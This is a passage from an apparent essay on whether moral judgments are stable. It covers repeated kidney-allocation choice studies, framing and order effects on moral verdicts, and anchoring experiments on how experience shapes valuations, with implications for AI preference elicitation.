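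The data also contain a good deal of stable disagreement. On one pair, participants as a group chose patient A 53 percent of the time and patient B 47 percent. But average stability on that pair was 86 percent, so most people usually chose the same patient each time they were asked.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight features per patient and 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They designed the six repeated pairs to vary in their number of trade-offs. The easiest pair had one feature favouring one patient and seven favouring the other, while the hardest had four favouring each. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair had more trade-offs. Most of the 1,410 people who started the study dropped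 out or failed attention checks, so these figures describe fairly dedicated participants.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The figure 14 percent appears in both the dilemma study and the first kidney study, but it measures different things. In the dilemma study it is the share of judgments that reversed between two sessions, while in the kidney study it is roughly how often people departed from their usual answer on the controversial pairs.

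For one person, we can easily convert between how often she departs from her favoured answer and how likely she is to flip between two occasions. If she departs from it 14 percent of the time and gives it the other 86 percent, her chance of flipping is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24 percent. Someone with a 14 percent chance of flipping gives her favoured answer about 92 percent of the time.

A group's average stability can't be converted into a flip rate without knowing how stability varies across people. If everyone in a group has a stability of 86 percent, the flip rate will be 24 percent. But if 28 percent of the group answer at random and the rest always give the same answer, average stability is still 86 percent and the flip rate is only 14 percent. Boerstler and colleagues published the distribution of stability for their controversial pairs, and it implies a flip rate of roughly 15 to 20 percent.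 This is close to the rates for the less stable of the six dilemmas, and somewhat below the 23 percent that Jenke and King found for choices between political candidates.

Response stability also depends on how many times the researcher asks. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will usually give one answer more often than the other by luck, and that answer then counts as her favoured one. Her stability averages 59 percent over twenty answers and 66 percent over six. The participants in the larger kidney study answered each repeated pair six to ten times, so coin-tossing would have produced 34 to 38 percent instability on average. Their 20 percent instability on the least stable pair is therefore more than half of what chance would produce, rather than the two fifths implied by a 50 percent baseline.

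### Why close calls are less stable

Both kidney teams found that people were less stable on pairs that were difficult for them personally. To measure difficulty, they estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices between pairs into scores. In this model, each patient's priority score is the sum of the patient's features multiplied by the participant's weights, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the participant is to choose the patient with the higher one:

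log (chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here w₁ is the weight on the first feature, and A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values for it. A pair is most difficult when the right-hand side is zero. On the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between the size of the gap and a participant's stability. Keswani and colleagues found the same tendency in a regression that also included response times and the number of features each participant used.

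Each study's measurement has a weakness. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights from all of a participant's choices, including the repeated pairs. Repeatedly switching on a pair pushes its estimated gap towards zero, so the method itself produces part of the correlation. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from other pairs. But they did not rescale the weights, which shrink when a person answers erratically, so a careless participant with strong views can appear to find everything difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size. Since each team avoided the other's problem and both found the correlation, it is probably real.

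Purely random disturbances change a person's answer more often when their preference is weak. The link therefore doesn't show that instability is more than random noise, although Keswani and colleagues take it as a sign that it is. In an earlier paper, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated this effect as "response noise", which makes answers more variable when two options are close in value, and treated it separately from a change in the preferences themselves.

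The link between difficulty and unstable judgments can't show that anyone's values were indeterminate. A participant may slightly but definitely prefer patient A, yet choose B because of a passing mood. Or she may regard the two as exactly equal, which is also a definite verdict. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent participant could pick different patients on different days while following the same policy.

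Indeterminacy predicts the link too. Suppose a participant's values imply only that a year on the waiting list is worth between half a year and two years of added life. If A has waited four years longer and B would gain five more years of life, her values don't decide between them. They would clearly favor A if B gained only one more year, and B if the gain were twenty. So she lacks a verdict on exactly the pairs that look close. But she has to choose each time, and the Bradley–Terry model turns her choices into one exact exchange rate, perhaps one for one. The researcher then records a narrow win for B. The model gives every participant a full set of exact weights in this way, whether or not her values contain them.

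This is awkward for AI developers because they also have the most to learn from close calls. If a participant always favours the patient with more dependents when everything else is equal, asking her again adds little. Her answers to close pairs show how she weighs dependents against other factors. Some systems therefore choose each question by how much the answer is likely to reveal. In the 2024 simulations, one such Bayesian system still beat random questioning when only the answers were noisy. When the weights themselves varied randomly, choosing the questions helped only if the variation was small. Whether the method is worth using therefore depends on why people waver, which developers usually don't know.

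### Changes in how people weigh the patients

A person could give steady answers to six repeated pairs while changing how she judges everything else. To check, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and used the models to predict 10,000 random pairs. Their measure of model stability is the rate at which two sessions' models agree, corrected for chance:

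model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, for instance, model stability is 0.6.

Some disagreement between models is inevitable because 60 choices are too few to determine a person's weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by simulating participants who always followed a fixed list of rules, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and considering dependents only to break a tie. In Study Two, models of the simulated participants agreed across sessions 89 percent of the time, while models of real participants agreed 80 percent of the time. The difference suggests that people change how they decide, although a strict list of rules may be easier for a model to learn than a consistent weighing of five features.

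Boerstler and colleagues also report that models of different people agreed 73 percent of the time, and they find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But they compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, and compared each person with themselves using models fitted to single sessions. Models fitted to less data contain more error, so the comparison understates how much people agree with themselves.

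Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by splitting them at the median of each measure:

| | Model stable | Model unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Response stable** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Response unstable** | 55 people | 153 people |

In both groups in the top row, people with stable answers tended to rely on a few features and to concentrate on them more as the sessions went on. The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models used more features and kept using them in much the same way. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable used the most features and changed the weights considerably between sessions. They also answered faster than the 55, which may mean they deliberated less.

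These numbers don't measure how common instability is, because a split at the median puts about half of the participants on each side however stable they all are. The measure of model stability adds up the agreement between successive sessions. Unless the researchers adjusted for the number of sessions, people who attended three would have lower totals than people who attended five, and some would count as unstable for that reason alone.

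There is better evidence that some people really changed. If a participant's views stay fixed and only her answers are noisy, a model trained on her first session should predict her last session as well as it predicts her second. In three of four tests, the models' predictions got worse over time for the group that was unstable on both measures. Agreement between sessions also fell slightly as the gap between them grew. Converse applied the same reasoning to political answers and found little sign that change accumulated over years, but moral choices show some sign of it within two weeks.

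Even so, Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from choices alone why a person changed. The people who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they thought mattered most, or they may have got tired of reading eight rows about each patient. A developer should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices could be identical. The researchers conclude that future studies will also need to collect people's reasons.

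### Whether people can tell which judgments will last

If people know which of their judgments are unstable, a researcher could ask how confident they are instead of repeating every question. Critics of philosophy had claimed that intuitions about particular cases shift with irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will shift. In two studies, Wright (*On intuitional stability*, 2010) found that people's intuitions were often stable and that people had some introspective awareness of this stability.

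Asher Koriat's *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012) offers an explanation of how this could work without any special access to one's own values. In his model, people deciding between two answers bring a few considerations to mind and choose the answer most of them favor. Their confidence depends on how well those considerations agree, so it is in effect an estimate of whether they would give the same answer next time.

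Suppose that 70 percent of the considerations Ana might think of favour deleting the chat program, and that she thinks of seven at random and goes with the majority. She will say yes 87 percent of the time, and has a 22 percent chance of giving different answers on two occasions. At least six of the seven will favour yes about a third of the time, and she will then feel sure of her answer. At least six will favour no only 0.4 percent of the time. When she says no, it will nearly always be by a narrow margin, so we should expect her to feel less sure than when she says yes.

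Koriat and Sorka (2015) confirmed this pattern in *The construction of categorization judgments* for questions such as whether olives are fruit. They asked 33 students 100 of these questions seven times over two sessions a week apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 90 on questions that a student always answered the same way and 72 on questions where the student's answer changed. When the answer changed, confidence averaged 74 for the student's more frequent answer and 63 for the less frequent one.

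Koriat also assumes that people with similar backgrounds draw on largely the same pool of considerations. This explains why confidence, consistency and consensus go together. The larger the share of the pool that favours one answer, the more likely people are to agree with each other, give the same answer when asked again, and feel sure of it.

The kidney choices fit this account only partly. People were less stable on controversial pairs, as expected. But if everyone had drawn on the same pool, each participant should have flipped about half the time on the pair that split 53 to 47. They flipped less than half that often. Participants must have had lasting differences in what they considered or how much weight they gave it.

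Confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In an early experiment, Koriat had people guess which of two words in an unfamiliar language meant "deep" and which "shallow". The test included many pairs that most people got wrong, and on those pairs people were more confident in the wrong answer. *Intuitions and Experiments* (Nagel 2011) applies this to philosophers' intuitions about what counts as knowledge. A strong intuition is likely to be shared but may still be mistaken, much as everyone sees the same optical illusion. Nagel still thinks intuitions have value, since we rightly trust our eyes despite illusions.

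If morality has facts that people can get wrong, a confident and perfectly stable judgment about the chat program could be a shared error. Low confidence is just as hard to interpret. It suggests that the considerations Ana thought of were in conflict, but she could feel equally unsure with or without values that give those considerations definite weights.

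## Changing the wording, order or format of the question

A researcher can keep a case fixed and deliberately change something about its presentation that has no bearing on the verdict. If the verdict changes, she has found a framing effect. Repeating the question unchanged, by contrast, leaves any differences between the two occasions to chance. Psychologists have varied the wording of a case, the cases that come before it and the form in which people answer. Researchers now test language models similarly, by rewording prompts.

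Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and otherwise all 600 would. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but 72 percent of the first group favoured the certain option, compared with 22 percent of the second, as McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*.

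### Why comparing two groups is not enough

Most framing experiments, including this one, show each version to a different group. Of the 109 articles on moral framing that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, only 19 contributed results from people who had seen both versions. Comparing groups shows the average effect of the wording but not how many people's answers it changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

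Suppose that 60 out of 100 people would delete the chat program when the form speaks of "letting her go", and 50 would when it speaks of "erasing what remains of her". Both of these populations fit the totals:

| Answer under "letting go", then under "erasing" | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, delete | 50 | 30 |
| Keep, keep | 40 | 20 |
| Delete, keep | 10 | 30 |
| Keep, delete | 0 | 20 |

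The difference between two groups who see different wordings gives only the minimum share of people whose answers would change with the wording. Two populations of the same size could show the same difference even if ten people change their answer in the first and fifty in the second. This happens if 30 of the fifty follow the wording and 20 go against it, perhaps because they notice an attempt to sway them. In the disease problem, the share of people who would change their answer could be anywhere from 50 to 94 percent.

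Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing groups is not enough to estimate accurately how much framing affects moral judgments. They therefore tested four types of moral framing effect by giving the same people the different versions. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Asking the same people twice creates the opposite problem, because some of them would have changed their answer anyway. We would also expect Population 2, on average, if nobody had a view and everyone answered at random, with a 60 percent chance of "delete" under one wording and 50 percent under the other. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated dilemmas without reframing them, 14 percent of the ratings crossed the midpoint. A framing study therefore needs a control group that sees the same version on both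 occasions.

Even with a control group, researchers can miss a strong frame if they only count changed answers. Suppose a person in the lean-and-disturbance model has no lean, and one wording pushes her towards yes by half a standard deviation of her usual disturbances while the other pushes her equally far towards no. She will say yes 69 percent of the time under the first wording and 31 percent under the second, which is a large effect. But her chance of giving two different answers rises only from 50 to 57 percent. The direction of the changes is much more informative, since she will answer yes to the first wording and no to the second about 48 percent of the time, and the reverse just under 10 percent.

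### What happens to professional philosophers

Wording and order may sway people only because they have never thought about the case before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack where it kills one. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into its path. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so reading another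 case first moved the average from mildly good to slightly bad. Order mattered less for the other cases. Drop averaged 4.8 when it came first and 4.3 when it came second, and Push averaged 5.5 and 5.2.

These results don't show that people have a more settled view of Push than of Switch, because different cases came before each one. Switch followed Push or Drop, while Push followed Switch. A reader who has just condemned the shove may decide that the switch is wrong because it too kills one person to save five, but few would reason as readily from the switch to the shove.

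Participants also answered two questions like the disease problem, one with each wording. On the first, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the risky option when the options were worded in terms of people dying, compared with 32 percent when they were worded in terms of people being saved. Among the non-philosophers, the figures were 83 and 43 percent, so the philosophers' gap was, if anything, slightly larger.

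More specific expertise did not help either. Forty percent of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the study, and 20 percent claimed expertise on it, but neither group showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated the two trolley cases equally bad when Switch came first and 56 percent did when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. Because there were only about a hundred ethicists, their larger shift could be chance, and the study could also have missed a modest benefit of expertise. The comparison of philosophers with other academics had many more participants and would very probably have detected even a small difference.

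Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases and distinguished between the two cases more often, so the instructions did affect their judgments. Yet the effects of order and wording were about as large as without the instructions. This result comes from only a minute of extra thought, so it is weak evidence of what weeks of reflection would do.

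Judgments about principles changed less. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the order of the cases had affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This time, 59 percent accepted it after seeing the cases in one order and 62 percent after seeing them in the other.

### Rankings that reverse with the format

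A researcher can also keep the wording of the case and change what people are asked to do with it. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies, with 719 participants in total, that compared killing a person directly to save many others with killing a person through some intervening mechanism to save only a few.

People rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated the two together. The reversal appeared both when different people did the two tasks and when the same people did both. A likely reason is that the number of people saved is hard to judge without something to compare it with, while direct killing looks bad on its own. If so, the separate ratings don't contradict the joint ones, because someone who rates each act separately hasn't said which is worse and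 may not have compared them.

The other reversals are harder to explain this way because every task involved a comparison or could easily have prompted one. In a matching task, people fill in a number that would make two options equally good. Someone might answer that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as acceptable as an indirect killing that saves five. If the direct killing in the story saves 100, this answer implies that it is the better act. Landy and colleagues found that people's answers favored the direct killing more often in matching than when they chose between the acts or rated them. They then repeated these comparisons with the same people doing the different tasks, and found that the reversals were related to how much people trust their intuition. They take the results to support the view that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot to suit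 the task.

The joint judgment is the better guide to a person's values if the number saved matters to her and she overlooked it when she saw the act alone. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) offers some support for joint evaluation. In this experiment, 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and gave the two cases different ratings 62 percent of the time. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes differences of one point, and by the same standard about half of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's ratings changed even though the dilemma stayed the same.

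The participants then answered again. Among those who again saw the cases on separate screens, 38 percent of the inconsistent pairs became fully consistent, some no doubt by chance, compared with 52 percent among those who saw both cases on one screen. A third group also had to look at their earlier answers and say whether these were consistent, but this did not clearly improve consistency further. Across all groups, 30 percent of the inconsistencies stayed exactly the same size, including some that people had openly recognised. Most people evidently want to treat like cases alike, but they can do so by changing either rating to match the other, without any view about which was right.

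### How much framing tells against moral judgment

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) sets out his argument as follows. Beliefs are unreliable in circumstances where framing affects them. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances, and people ought to know that it does. So in those circumstances, people need independent confirmation of their intuitions before they are justified in holding them.

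Demaree-Cotton replies that an effect can be real without being large enough to make a belief unreliable. She argues that reliability depends on the chance that a person would have judged differently under the other frame, which she estimates from the difference between the groups shown each frame. In one experiment, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the participants who read first about a lie to a stranger, 88 percent rated lying to a friend as worse, compared with 66 percent of those who read about the friend first. She infers that 22 percent of judgments depended on the order. By this method, an average of 20 percent of judgments would have changed under the other frame in the studies that found an effect. That is well below the 45 percent chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is too high for a belief to be justified.

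In the car example, at least 22 percent of participants changed their judgment, and up to 46 percent could have, because opposite shifts cancel out. McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between groups is not the chance that a random person's judgment depends on the frame, and that it hides how people differ. Demaree-Cotton notes that her 20 percent could mean that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are always swayed. As with flip rates, only repeated answers from the same people can distinguish these possibilities.

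On the other hand, 20 percent dependence on the frame doesn't imply 20 percent error. If there is a correct answer to a yes-or-no question, a person who changes with the wording is right under one version and wrong under the other. If both versions are equally common, she errs half the time, so a 20 percent share of such people adds only about 10 percentage points of error. (The people who never change may of course all be wrong.)

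McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described options in terms of either gains or losses. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a group from 60 to 40 percent in favour. But small studies with weak results were suspiciously rare, and many results were only just statistically significant. Adjusting for the missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.22, or roughly a move from 55 to 45 percent. This adjustment helps Demaree-Cotton's argument, since the effects in the published studies she relied on are probably inflated too. Still, the remaining effect is an average, so it could be this small even if wording moved many people in opposite directions.

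Evidence for some other influences has held up less well. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this literature, concludes that order effects are probably real but mostly confined to marginal cases. It finds little reason to believe that disgusting smells or clean hands change moral judgments, because several replications failed and the published results look heavily selected. Knobe (2020) goes further in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, arguing that intuitions are generally stable across situations. He says the same of demographic groups, but Stich and Machery (2023) reject his account of the evidence in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*.

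However, Knobe thinks the conflict within people is stable too. Many people feel drawn towards both an answer to a philosophical question and its opposite, and this tension persists from one situation to the next. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of moral luck. A careless driver who harms nobody seems to deserve little blame, an equally careless driver who kills someone seems to deserve a lot, and yet the outcome alone doesn't seem relevant to blame. Someone can hold all three intuitions steadily for years, though they can't all be right. Framing the question differently may then change that person's verdict by making one of the intuitions more prominent, without changing any of them.

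The strength of a verdict may change even when the verdict stays the same. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that this is a problem in its own right for moral philosophers. It also matters for measurement, because a yes-or-no question would show no change in a person who moves from "certainly wrong" to "slightly wrong".

Both sides in the dispute over reliability assume that one of the two answers is mistaken, which is reasonable if there is a correct verdict. But if Ana's value does not settle whether to delete the program, her answers under the two wordings may both be permissible, and we learn nothing from her error rate. We therefore can't treat a framing effect as evidence that her judgment is unreliable in this sense until we have shown on other grounds that a correct verdict exists.

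### Bracketing a verdict between opposed frames

Framing can still help locate the cases where a person's verdict can be moved. A researcher needs a case that varies by degree and two frames that push the verdict in opposite directions. Suppose she asks Ana how long the widower may keep the program before the company should delete it. Ana says one year when the researcher describes deletion as "letting her go", and five when she describes it as "erasing what remains of her". Under either wording, Ana would let him keep the program for up to one year and would have it deleted after five. Between one and five years, her verdict depends on the wording.

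The researcher should also repeat each wording on separate days, since some of the gap could be noise. If Ana's answers to the same wording differ by only a few months, noise can't explain a gap of four years. Weak frames will make the bracket too narrow, while a frame that brings in new facts or open social pressure may change people's answers to questions that their values clearly settle.

A wide bracket may only mean that Ana is suggestible. Someone who has just been asked whether a tower is taller than 500 metres will probably guess a greater height than someone asked about 50 metres, although the tower has a definite height that neither of them knows. To check this, the researcher can use the same two wordings in a version of the story where the dead woman had forbidden the program in writing. If Ana wants the program deleted at once under both wordings in that version, general suggestibility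 is a poor explanation of the four years.

She may also have read the two questions differently. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the two versions describe different outcomes, so it can be rational to prefer the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the same sentences had less effect when they came second. Researchers can test this explanation by writing "exactly 200" or asking participants what they understood. The wording of the answer also needs care. Someone can consistently think an act permissible without thinking it right, but many researchers treat "appropriate", "right" and "permissible" as synonyms, according to *It's not right but it's permitted*.

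Weak preference is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. Ana's value might set the limit at exactly three years, with each wording moving her answer two years away from it. Or it might rule out limits below one year and above five and leave those in between undetermined. Both cases produce the same bracket, from one year to five. Answers to a neutral wording should cluster around three years in the first case, but they could also cluster there in the second if Ana tends to pick the middle.

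A better test would show her both wordings together, some weeks after her first answer, and ask for a single limit. If people with the same starting bracket settle on three years whichever wording they saw first, that favours a weak but definite preference. If they settle near one year after starting with "letting her go" and near five after starting with "erasing", that favours indeterminacy. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a hint of this lasting influence from the first wording. Their participants' second answers to the disease-type questions were closer to an even split than first answers to the same wording, as they would be if some people repeated their first answer. But a person with a definite preference may also repeat her first answer to look consistent, which is why the delay matters.

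## Whether experience and reflection settle judgments on unfamiliar cases

An answer to a new case may be unstable only because it is early. If Ana spent a month thinking about chat programs that imitate the dead, or met several families who used them, she might stop changing her mind. That stability would not show whether her value had implied a verdict all along, which she only needed practice to find, or whether she formed the verdict during the month.

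### Novelty and difficulty

How hard a case is to judge doesn't depend only on how new it is. Families have argued for generations about whether to move a frail parent into a care home, and the decision hasn't become easy. Programs that imitate the dead are recent, but almost everyone would immediately condemn a company for making one beg a widower for money.

Most of the evidence so far doesn't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. In the kidney experiments, people wavered more on pairs with more trade-offs, but all the pairs were about equally unfamiliar, so those results are about difficulty. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein expected values to be unstable when issues are both unfamiliar and complex, which leaves open how much each contributes.

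A researcher could isolate the effect of novelty by matching cases for difficulty and varying only how familiar they are. In one version, the widower might read his wife's diaries every evening, and in the other he might talk to the program. In both, the daughter finds this unbearable and wants the diaries or the program destroyed. Independent judges could confirm that the stakes and the considerations on each side are similar. The researcher shouldn't match the cases by how often people change their answers, since that is what she wants to explain.

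She would then ask each person about both versions, and an easy version of each, in at least four sessions. If people change their answers more often on the program than on the diaries, but equally rarely on the two easy versions, confusion about the technology is an unlikely explanation. It would be even better to randomly assign some people to become familiar with such programs by judging cases about them for several weeks, because people who already know the technology may differ from others in many ways.

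No published experiment seems to combine these features. The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey tracks what Americans think about the moral status of digital minds, but it measures changes in public opinion rather than in each person's judgments. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare imaginary populations, which few had probably done before, but they didn't include familiar cases of matched difficulty. No one seems to have run such a test on judgments about new biotechnology either. So we don't know how much novelty adds to instability when difficulty is held fixed.

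### Machery on unusual cases

The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that we should often suspend judgment about the cases philosophers invent. Judgments about many of them vary with demographic group, order and wording, and Machery thinks this is partly because of the cases themselves. Many describe unusual situations, and many separate things that normally go together. For instance, violence usually does more harm than good, but in one case shoving a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar saves five people. The cases also contain vivid, irrelevant details that can sway readers. How well a person judges everyday cases may therefore be no guide to how well she judges these.

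One reply is that many philosophical cases are ordinary, such as someone looking at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to show the right time. Timothy Williamson has argued that people judge invented cases with the same abilities they use for real ones, so a reason to distrust judgments about invented cases may also be a reason to distrust judgments about real ones. Machery can answer that an ability may work well in normal conditions and badly in unusual ones, as eyesight does in fog. Defenders of odd cases also point out that philosophers need them for the same reason that scientists need artificial experiments. If violence and harm always occurred together, nobody could tell which made an act wrong.

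I think the first reply doesn't go far enough, because even very unusual cases can produce stable judgments. Few people have considered killing a patient to give the organs to five others, yet Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed their judgments on that case less than half as often as on the poisonous gas case. Unusualness alone can't explain that difference. Separating features that normally go together may matter more, but it often makes a case harder as well as less familiar. If Machery is right that such judgments are unreliable, there is a correct verdict for people to miss, so we can't use his argument to identify when a value has no verdict.

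### Two predictions about experience

The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered-preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes it as the claim that people have coherent preferences but may not reveal them in unfamiliar tasks, where biases affect their choices. According to the hypothesis, with enough incentive and experience, their considered choices come to reflect those preferences. Kahneman objected that Plott takes rationality for granted and uses psychology only to explain departures from it. The hypothesis is also hard to refute unless its defenders say how much experience is enough.

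Suppose two groups start from different questions about the same unfamiliar thing. If experience uncovers an existing value, the two groups' answers should converge. If experience constructs the value, each group's answers should become steady, but they should settle at a point that depends on the group's starting question.

### Coherent arbitrariness

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether experience settles judgments by using an annoying noise, which has no market price and can be sampled before people value it. In one experiment, 132 people at MIT heard a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for an anchor price of 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for sounds lasting 10, 30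 or 60 seconds, nine times in all. After each answer, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the price the person had named, they heard the sound and received the computer's price, so answering honestly was the best strategy.

People with the 10-cent anchor asked for 40 cents on average, and people with the 50-cent anchor asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, in similar proportions, so each group's answers seemed to come from a settled dislike of noise. Yet the gap between the groups did not noticeably narrow over the nine trials. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of orderly answers and an arbitrary starting level "coherent arbitrariness."

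They explain it by supposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices instead of one price. Someone might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an average wine, and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Asked whether she would buy the average bottle for $25, she has to answer, and happens to say yes. From then on, the average wine must be worth at least $25 to her, and the rare one more than that. Her later answers are consistent because she fits them to the first, which her values didn't determine.

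The first answer can shape later ones. In another experiment, 90 students turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum of money and said whether they would accept it for listening to five minutes of the noise. They then priced three durations, some starting with the shortest and others with the longest. Both groups tended to start with a price fairly near their original sum and adjust from there.

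| Sound | Average price when it came first | Average price when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

Everyone had heard the noise, so ignorance of what it was like is unlikely to explain these differences. The anchor had no detectable effect on how the students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They seem to have known roughly how bad the noise was but lacked a fixed way to turn that into dollars. The effect also appeared without money. When people had to choose between the noise and an unpleasant drink, an anchor of one minute led them to accept up to 82 seconds of noise on average, and an anchor of three minutes led them to accept up to 162.

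Ariely and colleagues also held auctions in groups of six to eight, in which the three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the fourth-lowest bid. The average bid for a 60-second sound was 67 cents with a 10-cent anchor and $2.11 with a $1 anchor. Bids within each group moved closer together over the nine rounds, but the 10-cent and $1 groups did not converge with each other. Growing agreement within a group therefore doesn't show that participants were discovering how much they minded the noise, since they could see each other's bids and had all started from the same anchor.

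### How much experience is enough

Nine trials in 25 minutes is little experience. Suppose people do have a true price and each trial closes a tenth of the remaining distance to it. The gap between the groups would shrink by 57 percent between the first trial and the ninth, which the researchers might well have noticed. If each trial closed only 2 percent of the distance, the gap would shrink by 15 percent, which would be easy to miss with about 44 people per condition.

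The anchor also affected how much experience people got. Those with the high anchor asked for more money, so the computer's price exceeded theirs less often, and they heard 2.8 of the nine sounds on average, compared with 4.5 in the low-anchor group. Something similar could happen with moral judgments. If Ana at first finds such programs ghoulish, she will probably avoid the families who use them and never learn anything that could change her mind.

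Another worry is that people may treat an anchor as information about what a reasonable price is, in which case they would be trying to learn something they don't know. To test this, the researchers played people three different noises, each with its own anchor. The anchors rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for one group and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the other. If anchors were only information, their order shouldn't matter, and both groups should have asked for about the same amount by the third noise. The group that started at 90 cents still asked for more, 63 cents against 45. This 18-cent gap was smaller than the 39-cent gap after the first anchor, so the later anchors did affect people, but not enough to cancel the effect of the first.

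Other researchers have found smaller effects than the original study, in which business students in the top fifth of their class by social security number offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, repeated the procedure and found only very weak effects for common goods and none for simple lotteries. Maniadis and other colleagues later combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early studies. The effect was larger when the anchor was not random, which suggests that some people treat anchors as hints. Coherent arbitrariness is probably real, but it is weaker than the most striking results suggest.

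Some evidence favours the view that people discover their values through experience. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, repeatedly asked people what they would pay for something, to test whether their values were fully formed, learned through repetition, or coherent but arbitrary. Answers converged with practice towards what standard economic theory predicts, so the researchers rejected the possibilities that values were fully formed or arbitrary. But Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, found that price cues changed people's valuations, and that these effects persisted to varying degrees despite further market experience.

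Experience may remove some inconsistencies and leave others alone. People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. When Loomes, Starmer and Sugden repeated a market several times, this gap shrank, but preference reversals between choosing and pricing did not. So a judgment that people still hold after much practice may still have its original biases.

### Becoming consistent with oneself

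Practice seems to make people's choices more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 39 students make twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rate all six ovens that had appeared. The share of choices that contradicted these ratings fell from 60 percent in the first half to 49 percent in the second. The students also chose faster and became surer of how much weight to give price, capacity and power.

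This is a modest improvement, because a student who chose at random would contradict her ratings about two thirds of the time. The measure also favours later choices, because students gave their ratings at the end. If their preferences had drifted at a constant pace without settling, later choices would still have matched the ratings better.

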